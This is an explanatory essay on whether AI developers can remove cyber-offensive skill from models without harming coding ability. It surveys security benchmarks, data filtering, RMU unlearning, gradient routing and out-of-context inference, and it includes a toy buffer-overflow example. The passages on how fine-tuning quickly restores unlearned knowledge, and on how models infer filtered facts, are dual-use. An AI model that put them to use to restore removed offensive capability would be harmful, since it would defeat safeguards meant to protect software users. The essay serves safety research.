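# Separating cyber capability from general AI capability, and whether omitting security content from training works

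## What it would mean to separate security skill from general ability

An AI model's cyber capability is its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and computer networks. This ability is close to the skill that companies sell in AI programming assistants, because finding a flaw is part of both repairing it and misusing it. The same is true for human programmers.

The overlap mattered less while the models were weak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, whereas the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level ones. Developers would now like a model that can write good software but cannot break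 into it. Most attempts to build one change some part of training, so it helps to know what each stage can contribute.

### Where in training the skill can come from

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and code from a very large collection. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes using text from public web pages, books, academic papers, code and scientific material. The larger of its two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments and their equivalents in images and sound). Unless somebody removes it, a collection like that will contain a lot of security material, such as public notices about flaws, lecture notes, and the source code of programs before and after a repair. Pretraining can therefore supply the facts about security, along with everything a model needs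 to understand programs.

Mid-training comes next and continues the same kind of training on a smaller, selected set of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it to mean an intermediate phase with more specialised data, often code and mathematics, mixed with some of the general collection. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says the purpose is to strengthen chosen abilities, such as coding and reasoning, while keeping the general ones. Xiaomi used this stage to train its models on whole code repositories and records of agents (models that operate software tools over many steps) at work. A record of someone tracking down a bug from start to finish is still text, but it contains much more about how to do the job than a definition of the bug would.

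A model gets its real practice during reinforcement learning (RL), when it trains by trial and reward in RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. For each batch, Xiaomi drew 1,568 tasks, let the model attempt each one 16 times, and reinforced the attempts that scored better than the others on the same task. Coding made up 68% of the tasks and cyber security 4%. In the security tasks, the model receives a software project and a description of a known flaw, and must construct an input that triggers it. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases. The scoring program accepts a crash only if its type and its place in the code match the record for that flaw, since a large program can crash in dozens of other ways.

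Such a task teaches the model few facts. It can give the model a better sense of where to look and what to try after a failed attempt, but coding tasks teach much of that too, and Xiaomi's mixture has seventeen coding tasks for every security task.

### What cyber capability consists of, and how people test it

The simplest part of security skill to define is knowledge of security facts, which multiple-choice questions can measure. The benchmarks in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) include SecEval, with 1,225 questions on broad security knowledge, SecBench, with 595, and a set of 2,500 on threat intelligence. In a related test, the model reads an entry from the public catalogue of known flaws and identifies the general class of weakness it belongs to. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model could do well on all of them and still be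 unable to find anything wrong with a real program.

Capture-the-flag puzzles are somewhat closer to real security work. The model is given a small target with a built-in weakness, and it usually has to both find the weakness and exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". AISI cautions that even expert-level puzzles test specific skills in isolation. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses both knowledge questions and capture-the-flag challenges to assess a coding model, and it likewise treats the challenges as only "partial proxies" for attacking a real company's network.

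Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that could be misused, and the natural test is real code with no hint about where the flaw is. Anthropic runs such a test on open-source programs from the OSS-Fuzz collection. The model gets one of about 830 entry points into 228 projects and no clue about any particular flaw, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. In the widely reported benchmark CyberGym, by contrast, the model usually receives a description of the bug and has to produce an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that CyberGym has four levels, which differ only in how much the model is told beforehand, and that at the lowest level it gets only the source code. A high score at the other levels shows that a model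 can reproduce a flaw somebody else found.

Exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working way to misuse it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows that a bug is reachable, but not whether an attacker could do any harm with it. To measure progress beyond that point, *ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 stages that a program can check, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choosing. It uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitGym has almost 900 flaws and gives the model an input that already triggers each one, so the result does not depend on finding the flaw. *CyberDualEval* (2026) divides each of its 430 cases into an analysis phase, a proof-of-concept phase and an exploit phase.

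Two models can perform about equally on one cyber security test and very differently on another. Xiaomi's large and small models scored 94.0 and 95.1 on CyberGym, but 17.8 and 6.0 on ExploitGym. Testing them only on CyberGym would have missed the large model's advantage in exploit development. A claim that some intervention "reduced cyber capability" is therefore incomplete without specifying which part of that capability was reduced.

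That leaves many-step operations. A real intrusion chains dozens of actions across several machines, and a model that is good at each action may still lose track of the whole operation. Researchers test this on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI cautions that the range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm, so the result applies to small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already has access. The score also depends on how much computation the testers allow, and performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

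### Four things "separate" can mean

One way to separate security skill from general ability is data filtering, which means removing documents or passages on a chosen subject, in this case security, before training. Another is to keep the text but drop the RL environments in which a model practices reproducing or exploiting security flaws. A developer can do both. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, reported finding cyber material in its mid-training data and vulnerability-research tasks among its RL environments, and removed both, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

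A developer who already has a trained model can try to remove the skill through unlearning, which means changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The remaining option, gating, leaves the skill in place and restricts its use. Gating separates people or requests rather than abilities, usually with a second model that screens the traffic. It does little once a developer publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the screen.

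Public statements often blur these senses. In particular, a model "not trained on cyber tasks" may still have read a great deal about security. Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train" Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The same document lists publicly available information from the internet as one source of the training data, and describes the filtering of that data only in general terms, such as the removal of duplicates. The statement about tasks concerns what the model practiced, so it gives no reason to think the model never read a security textbook.

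The word "deliberately" also leaves room for incidental training on security. Xiaomi builds part of its coding practice from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared project, and some pull requests repair security flaws. A developer can therefore do a little security training without intending to, which seems to be roughly what Moonshot found.

### A length that the input supplies

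Even if a developer removed every document that names or explains a certain flaw, the model might still recognise it, as a small example shows.

A routine stores the names of hotel guests. Each record it receives starts with the length of the name, followed by the name itself. The programmer has set aside 16 bytes of memory for the name, and the guest's room number is stored directly after them.

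```
n = the first number in the record
copy the next n bytes of the record into name
```

For a guest called Ada, the first number is 3 and the routine correctly copies three letters. If a record's first number is 20, the routine copies 20 bytes, because neither line checks that number against the 16 bytes set aside for the name. The last four bytes overwrite the room number, which comes right after the name in memory, and the hotel sends the guest to the wrong room.

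A reader can work out this flaw on paper by knowing that variables can lie next to each other in memory and that a copy of n bytes writes n bytes. The reader doesn't need to know the flaw's usual name, "buffer overflow", or to have seen a report of an attack. The code itself shows the general problem, which is that the routine uses a number without checking that it is safe.

Repairing the flaw takes the same insight as finding it. Before copying, the routine should check that n is no greater than 16 and no greater than the number of bytes that arrived after it, and reject the record otherwise. Without the second check, a record that gives its length as twelve letters but contains only three would cause the routine to copy nine bytes belonging to something else. A programming assistant should be able to write these checks, and a model that knows why they are necessary has recognised the flaw.

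This argument is about what knowledge of programming contains, and it should not carry too much weight. It doesn't show whether a particular model would draw the inference unprompted in a program of a million lines. Seeing that a number can go wrong is also not the same as developing an exploit, which Lee still describes as an "emerging frontier capability" for well-defended targets. If anything, the example suggests that security skill overlaps most with ordinary programming in recognising flaws, and perhaps less in the later steps. If so, an intervention could succeed on one part of cyber capability and fail on another.

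### Measuring a differential reduction

Any crude damage to a model will make it worse at hacking. Developers instead want differential reduction, which means lowering one capability more than the others. In a post quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said that while training an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

To measure how well an intervention separates security skill from general ability, researchers need two models that are identical except for the intervention, a security test, and a general coding test. They then compare how far the treated model scores below the untreated one on each test.

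The untreated twin is essential, and an older model is a poor substitute for it. Moonshot's case shows how poor. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model nevertheless beat its own predecessor. Measured against the twin, cyber capability fell; measured against the predecessor, it rose, because everything else about the model had improved in the meantime. (These are the company's figures, and nobody has verified them independently.)

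A fall from 90.5% to 81.0% is 9.5 percentage points, but it doubles the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Percentage points are misleading in this way near both ends of the scale. A one-point drop from 99% to 98% doubles the failures, and one from 2% to 1% halves the successes, while one from 50% to 49% changes both very little.

The usual remedy is to convert each score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, into its log-odds:

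log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p / (1 − p) is the ratio of successes to failures and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% becomes 0, higher scores become positive and lower ones negative. The scale spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, which percentage points compress too much. Moonshot's scores become 2.25 and 1.45, a fall of 0.80. The same fall from a starting score of 50% would take the model to 31%, a loss of 19 points.

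Converting scores to log-odds can reverse a comparison. On SEC Bench Pro, where models must reproduce complex flaws from bug reports, Xiaomi's large model led its small one by 18.8 points (66.3 to 47.5). On ExploitGym, which tests exploit development, the lead was 11.8 points (17.8 to 6.0). In log-odds the leads are 0.78 and 1.22, so the large model's advantage is greater in exploit development, even though it is smaller in points.

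The differential reduction is S − C, where S is the fall in log-odds on the security test and C is the fall on the coding test. If a filtered model lost 0.80 on security, as Moonshot's did, and its coding score fell from 72% to 70% (invented figures for illustration), C would be about 0.10 and the differential reduction about 0.70. If coding had also fallen by 0.80, the difference would be zero, and the developer would simply have made a worse model.

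Converting scores to log-odds does not fix a test that is too hard or too easy. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, and close to those values a handful of tasks can dominate the result. Xiaomi's previous large model scored 0.2% on ExploitGym, which is about two successes if the whole set was run once. A third success would have raised the log-odds by 0.4. Near 100%, the last few failures may be faults in the test, and Xiaomi had to correct some of CyberGym's environments before using them. Anthropic stopped using CyberGym because the best models had come too close to the maximum score.

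The choice of coding test matters just as much. If both models score near 100% on it, the test will hardly show real damage to coding ability, and the differential reduction will look better than it is. A general coding score can also stay the same even if the model stops writing the length check in the hotel's routine. A careful comparison would separately test how well the models repair flaws.

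## 2023 to 2025: proposals to leave security out, and attempts to remove it from the weights

In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum known for debates about AI risk, proposed that developers leave dangerous information out of the training data of their most capable models. The proposal covered cyber security and knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, but the contributor had a background in security and took the examples from that field.

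The list of material to leave out included every entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, explanations of whole classes of flaw (such as overflows like the one in the hotel's routine), the protections that operating systems use against attacks, the techniques for defeating those protections, and security tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails. The author thought a small language model could easily learn to recognise such text. It could miss some of it, because models at the time learned little from a handful of examples. Most users would never notice the gap, since few need this material and it forms a fairly self-contained subject.

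A filtered model could still regain the knowledge by looking it up, or it could invent attacks without knowing which protections it had to defeat. The author expected models to become dangerous for other reasons before they could do either, so the filter would provide a useful delay. But models soon learned to look things up, and agents that search the web are now ordinary products. Another commenter worried that the proposal would distract people from the danger of an AI clever enough to learn hacking from scratch, and the author agreed that filtering would not solve that problem.

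The main objection was that a model trained without security content would write insecure code. Some of that code would go online without competent review, and certain flaws let an attacker take full control of the machine running it, so the filter would add machines to botnets (networks of hijacked computers). At best, the model would warn users that it could not write secure code, and users in a hurry would ignore the warning. The objector thought it safer to leave out all code, because then the model would not appear to solve one problem while creating another.

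The author replied that writing safe code and attacking code take quite different knowledge. Programmers need to know common kinds of flaw and how to avoid them, and that material should probably stay in the training data, at least for coding models. They do not need to know exploit techniques, the details of flaws that other people found in the past few years, or the operating system's protections, which work without their help.

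This reply is a larger concession than it seems, because the original list included explanations of classes of flaw, which programmers need to avoid those flaws. Once the explanations are back in the training data, the model can also use them to find the same flaws in other people's code, like the missing length check in the hotel's routine.

The author's argument is stronger for protections and exploit techniques. One common protection loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker cannot tell where they are. Somebody building a web shop never has to think about this protection or how to defeat it. People who write compilers and operating systems do have to, but there are few of them, and an AI developer could give them a separate model.

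Known flaws and fuzzers are harder to place than the other items on the list. A programmer doesn't need to know about past flaws to write a new function, but may import one by choosing an outdated library. A tool that checks library versions against the public catalogue can catch this, so the model doesn't need to be trained on those flaws. OSS-Fuzz exists to help projects fix their bugs, so a tutorial on fuzzing is as much about software quality as about attack.

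The objection seems right about vulnerability discovery and mostly wrong about exploit development. However, both sides relied on argument, and neither had trained or tested a filtered model.

### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public set of multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first release had 4,157 questions, 2,225 of them on cyber security. The version published in conference proceedings later that year has 3,668 in all.

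Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions around four stages of an attack: gathering information about the target, weaponization and vulnerability discovery, breaking in, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. About two thirds of the cyber questions in the first release cover weaponization and vulnerability discovery, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest stage. These questions require the model to interpret source code, low-level machine instructions or captured network traffic. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

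Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore asked about topics one step removed from the hazard, such as its precursors or components, and preferred material used mainly for offense. They reasoned that a model that lacked this knowledge would also lack the more dangerous knowledge that depends on it.

Every WMDP-Cyber question is multiple choice with four options, so the benchmark leaves out anything that takes several steps or requires a tool. It mostly tests knowledge, with some code reading. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into an attack. The benchmark also did not separate weak models from strong ones very well. In the first release, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 51.8%, while Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 42.9%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge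 test covering 57 school and university subjects, the same two models were 25 points apart.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues built the benchmark partly to test unlearning, and they also supplied their own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU is a short round of extra training that changes a finished model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. The training is meant to scramble these numbers when the text is about a dangerous subject and leave them unchanged otherwise.

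The method needs two collections of text. For the security part of the "forget" collection, the researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "fuzzing tutorial", "dynamic analysis" and "network sniffing". Another language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive security content, and the researchers kept only passages that scored 9 or higher. The "retain" collection, which stands for everything the model should keep, consisted of Wikipedia articles.

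Next, the researchers choose one layer of the model and draw a random direction u, a list of numbers whose overall length is 1. They multiply it by a large constant c, and the result, c·u, serves as a fixed target for the rest of the training. For each token in a forget text, the training program measures how far the layer's activations are from that target. For each token in a retain text, it measures how far they are from the activations of the original model. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the squared distances:

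loss = ‖new(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖new(retain) − old(retain)‖²

The constant α sets how much preserving the model counts against forgetting. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the layer had only two activations per token. One passage about exploits produces (0.3, −1.1) and another produces (−0.8, 0.5). If the target is (30, 40), training moves both passages towards that same distant point. The later layers then receive nearly identical, enormous numbers for every such passage and cannot extract useful information from them. The procedure does not try to locate where the model stores a fact.

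### What RMU removed, and what went with it

RMU did much better than earlier methods. On Zephyr-7B, an older method called LLMU lowered the WMDP-Cyber score by only 4.5 points and the MMLU score by 13.4. RMU lowered the cyber score by 15.8 points and MMLU by one. The table gives results for RMU and for CUT, a similar method used in the first version of Li and colleagues' paper. Scores are percentages before and after unlearning, and random guessing would give 25. The last two columns are individual MMLU subjects.

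| Model and method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 50 → 49 | 65 → 45 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 50 → 47 | 63 → 50 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 67 → 52 | 84 → 46 |

The Center for AI Safety's web page on the work, *The WMDP Benchmark*, described accuracy on general-knowledge tests as "nearly untouched". That is a fair description of Zephyr's MMLU average, but an average over 57 subjects can hide a large drop in one of them. If every subject counts equally, a 20-point drop in one lowers the average by only about a third of a point. The last column shows the damage on questions about introductory computer security, knowledge that Li and colleagues wanted to keep.

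After correcting for guessing, Zephyr's WMDP-Cyber score fell by about five sixths, from 19 points above the guessing level to 3.2, and its computer-security score fell by half, from 40 points to 20. (Raw log-odds would suggest that computer security suffered more, 0.82 against 0.69, because that scale ignores guessing.) RMU therefore removed a larger share of the targeted knowledge than of related computer-security knowledge, but the loss in the latter was still large. Scores for computer science as a whole held up well in Zephyr but dropped considerably in the larger Yi-34B.

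The loss formula suggests why. Its second term protects only what appears in the retain texts, and general Wikipedia articles contain little about computer security. Li and colleagues had collected a more suitable set, with texts on operating systems, databases, web development and systems programming. They did not use it, because RMU worked better when the retain texts were unlike the forget texts. Similar texts risked reteaching the model what it was meant to forget. If ordinary programming texts can do that, "offensive" knowledge is not clearly separate from ordinary programming knowledge.

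The same problem occurs in subjects other than security. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of international and professional law, the model's score on jurisprudence, which they meant to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the problem to RMU disturbing activations without regard to the features they carry. It proposes disturbing them more selectively when wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap inside the model.

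None of these scores comes from a test in which the model writes a program, so they cannot settle the insecure-code objection. Still, a model that has lost half of its above-chance knowledge of basic computer security seems unlikely to write secure code. Li and colleagues considered the cyber questions useful for measurement, but thought that unlearning might do more good in biology, where some knowledge is mainly offensive, than in security, where most knowledge serves attackers and defenders alike. For security, they proposed combining unlearning with controlled access, so that the public would get the unlearned model and approved professionals would get the original.

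### How quickly the knowledge comes back

At first RMU seemed robust. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the right answers from the model's activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the model treated with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500. The prompt search was tested on one biology question and one security question.

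Li and colleagues also applied their method to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, and then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow set of texts) with one of their security collections. Its WMDP-Cyber performance returned. The text of the paper says they used the retain collection, which includes ordinary programming material, but the caption to the results says they used the forget collection. The difference matters because recovery from ordinary programming texts would mean that a well-meaning customer could undo the unlearning by accident.

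Li and colleagues had closed models in mind, so they did not count this as a failure. A company that keeps the weights can let a customer fine-tune a model, then apply the unlearning just before deploying it. Nobody can do that for open weights, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user can easily restore the knowledge in those models.

Later work found the same weakness in unlearning generally. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, write that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can reverse it, with negligible compute. Reviewing earlier experiments, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, write that fine-tuning on "a tiny number of data points" restores the lost abilities. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used RMU to remove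 biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then restored its original performance on the subject by training it on 13 million tokens of biology text.

RMU probably leaves much of the knowledge in the weights and blocks access to it, since a little training restores that access. A model that had truly lost a subject should need about as much text to learn it as one that never studied it, and in the same experiment models trained without biology articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis of the treated Zephyr model, reaches a similar conclusion.

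### Gradient routing

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a developer decide before training where in a model particular knowledge will go, instead of searching for it once the model is finished.

In ordinary training, a program works out how a small change to each weight would have improved the model's latest prediction. This set of changes is the gradient. Every text can alter every weight, so knowledge of security ends up spread through the whole network, mixed with everything else. Gradient routing multiplies the changes by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form:

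change to weight w from text x = m(x, w) × ordinary change

Here m is 1 if the developer allows the text to change the weight and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has a large main block of weights and a small side block. For texts about exploits, m is 0 for every weight in the main block, so the model uses all its weights to read the text, but only the side block's weights change. The developer deletes the side block after training.

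Cloud and colleagues tried this on a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to handle stories that mentioned a forest, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some of the layers, confined what the model learned from selected words in the tree stories mainly to those neurons, and removed them at the end. Very brief further training on the other stories repaired the damage from the removal. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, the method worked better than every alternative they tested, including filtering out the labelled stories before training. They also report that it scales to a model with 700 million parameters.

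Labels can be good enough for routing but not for filtering because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another experiment, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California", to one position in its activations. Afterwards that position also responded to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Once part of the network has begun to specialise in a subject, related material tends to collect there. Filtering has no such effect, so the model learns from a text the filter misses as it would from any other.

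Missed texts were a minor problem for the 2023 proposal because models then learned so little from a few examples. But Shilov and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled material might be enough to produce a dangerous ability.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, is a stricter form of the earlier gradient routing. Gradient routing blocks the gradient where it passes through a layer's outputs, which disturbs the training of other weights and still lets some unwanted knowledge into the main block. Selective gradient masking computes the gradient as usual, then sets to zero every change that an unwanted text would make to the main block.

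It also divides the training data into three groups. Texts clearly about the unwanted subject change only the side block. For clearly harmless texts, the program switches the side block off, so the main block has to learn to work without it. Doubtful texts go through ordinary training and can change any weight. The developer relies on absorption to send most of the unwanted knowledge in this last group to the side block.

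In their first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. The side block took up about 3% of the relevant parts of each layer. They then hid a growing share of the Spanish stories among the doubtful texts, to imitate a classifier that misses some of what it should catch. With filtering, a few missed stories were enough to improve the model's Spanish quickly. Masking slowed that improvement but left the model's English somewhat worse than filtering did. Less Spanish leaked into the main block in larger models, though the largest in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

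In a second, more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and used masking to remove biology knowledge, with labels from an automatic classifier. They compared masking with two filters, one that left out biology articles and a broader one that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. Masking required about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

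Masking also held up far better than RMU against relearning. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, about seven times as many as the RMU model. That matched the broader filter and slightly exceeded the narrower one, which needed 85 million. Removal with a side block is therefore about as durable as never having trained on the subject, though the model can still relearn it.

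### One training run, two models

A developer can copy the whole network before deleting the side block, so one training run yields a model with the dangerous knowledge and a model without it. Maiwald and colleagues count this as an advantage over filtering, because the developer could reserve the complete version for trusted users. Filtering would take two training runs to produce both models. Unlearning also produces a pair, the original and the treated copy, but the treated copy is fragile. A developer that publishes the weights must leave out the side block.

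This would suit security well, since defenders need the knowledge that developers want to keep from attackers. But the tests so far provide little evidence about whether the separation would work there. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish and biology, and Cloud and colleagues' comparison used stories about trees. None of these experiments measured the effect on a model's ability to program or find flaws in software. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2026 successor, *Modular pretraining enables access control* by Roland and colleagues, in which removal became more thorough as model size increased, up to 5 billion parameters. That result is relevant to the worry about scale, but it doesn't show whether the method would work on a harder subject such as security.

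Spanish is easy to separate because a Spanish story consists largely of words that no English story contains. Biology is harder, but an article about railways still teaches a model little about cells. Security would be harder still, because every correct length check in an ordinary program teaches the model a little about what goes wrong without one, and a developer who wants a good programming assistant has to let such programs train the main block. Masking controls which part of the model learns from a given text, but it cannot stop the main block from learning the same thing from another text that the developer wants to keep. The method might therefore work better for exploit techniques, which ordinary programs seldom illustrate, than for finding flaws.

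*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea from training on text to reinforcement learning, using models with 135 million and 8 billion parameters. The model gets two small sets of additional weights, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour in an attempt, that attempt changes only the set to discard, and the program doubles the change to keep the overall pressure to learn the same. The method is used here to remove unintended behaviours rather than a field of knowledge. A developer could in principle route practice on security tasks to the set to discard in the same way, but the far more numerous coding tasks would still train the set that is kept.

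## 2023 to 2026: whether a model can work out what its training data omits

Data filtering and gradient routing control what a model learns from particular texts, but they don't stop it from getting the same knowledge in other ways. The model may infer the missing knowledge during training, from hints scattered across the texts that remain. It may derive the knowledge later, while reasoning step by step about a user's problem. If it can run programs, it may discover the knowledge by trying something and observing the result. It doesn't need to work anything out if a user pastes the missing text into the prompt or a web search finds it.

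The easiest way to give a model omitted content is to supply the text while the model is in use, and this problem also arises outside security. Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may achieve less in protein models that can access related proteins while in use. A developer can limit this only while it controls the model's input, and it loses that control once it publishes the weights. It is harder to determine how much a model can recover without such help, and most of the relevant experiments concern inference during training.

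### From a description to an action

Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context window, the text available to the model as it answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model must immediately answer who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. It has to combine internally the facts that she was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year's prize. In other cases, part of the reasoning seems to happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to store many related examples.

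In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, for this ability. They fine-tuned it on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. Then they asked the model a question in English, to be answered as Pangolin, and checked whether the reply was in German. The training texts contained no examples of Pangolin answering, and the question did not mention German.

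After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time across the seven chatbots. The original model scored 2%, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When they used 300 paraphrases instead of copies, accuracy rose to 17%. Accuracy was lower when the model had to combine two documents. One said that a company called Latent made Pangolin, the other said that Pangolin answers in German, and the question mentioned only Latent. The best model scored 9% on this task. Larger models generally did better. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them.

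This is mildly encouraging for filtering. If a model must be trained on many different wordings of a fact before it can use it, a filter that removes most of those wordings may do some good even if it misses a few documents. But the threshold may be low, because paraphrasing only a tenth of the training texts raised accuracy clearly above the original model's.

### The unnamed city

Berglund and colleagues gave the model each fact outright. The case where no document states the fact matters more for filtering, and Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) designed the experiments in *Connecting the Dots* with it in mind. They suppose that a developer deletes every statement of a dangerous fact but leaves indirect evidence of it elsewhere, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures, and they ask whether the model could put the evidence together.

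They used the identity of a city as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous fact. They gave each of five large cities a meaningless label, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, on distances and compass directions between the labelled cities and known ones. One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from Santiago gives a second circle, which crosses the first in at most two places, and a third distance is usually enough to choose between them. City 50337 is Paris, but no single example contains enough information to identify it.

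To make the task harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour, and added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance. Every hidden city had 5,045 training examples. After training, the model had to name the city without seeing any of the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning. It gave the correct name 56% of the time on average across ten training runs with different labels and wordings. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked which of five foods was common in the city, with the other four coming from neighbouring countries, it put 57% of its probability on the right answer.

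The model probably did this inference during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an untreated GPT-3.5, it did no better than its baseline. (They didn't let it reason in writing, which might have changed the result.)

The other four tasks used the same design with different hidden information.

| Task | What the model saw in training | What it had to infer | Result |
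|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of several coins | Whether a biased coin favours one side 70% or 80% of the time | All models leaned towards 80%, but the strength of the leaning identified the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names | A definition of each function in Python | Correct for most of the simple functions, worse for those that both multiply and add |
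| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two functions, with no names at all | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% of the probability on the correct value, on average, for GPT-3.5 |

Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have pooled evidence from many training examples. Treutlein and colleagues tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on every task except Functions, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. Llama 3, an open-weight model, gave similar results on the parity task. However, combining inferred facts was difficult. When a model had to apply one hidden function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%, even though its training included examples of combining other functions this way.

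### Paris was in the training data all along

GPT-3.5 had been trained on a great deal of text about Paris before it was fine-tuned on distances. It had to infer which familiar city a new label referred to. Every training example and every question also included an instruction explaining that a GPS company had given cities code numbers, so the model did not have to infer that the labels stood for cities. A filter is supposed to leave a model with only clues to something its training data never describes.

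Later findings have the same limitation. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises work by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could afterwards state that the code it writes is insecure. Another model, trained to give 19th-century names for birds, began to act as if it came from the 19th century on other topics too. Both models generalised well beyond their fine-tuning data, but they had presumably already learned what insecure code and the 19th century were. Berglund and colleagues make the same point about their chatbots, noting that GPT-3 had already learned German and that a tougher test would use tasks that never occurred in pretraining.

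One of the failures in *Connecting the Dots* suggests what might happen in that tougher test. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to other places in Turkey. The model could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing it from a small French city. It seems to have chosen the best-known city that roughly fitted the distances, despite evidence for a more obscure one. If a filter has made an attack technique rare in the training data, a model might similarly mistake clues about that technique for signs of a common programming error.

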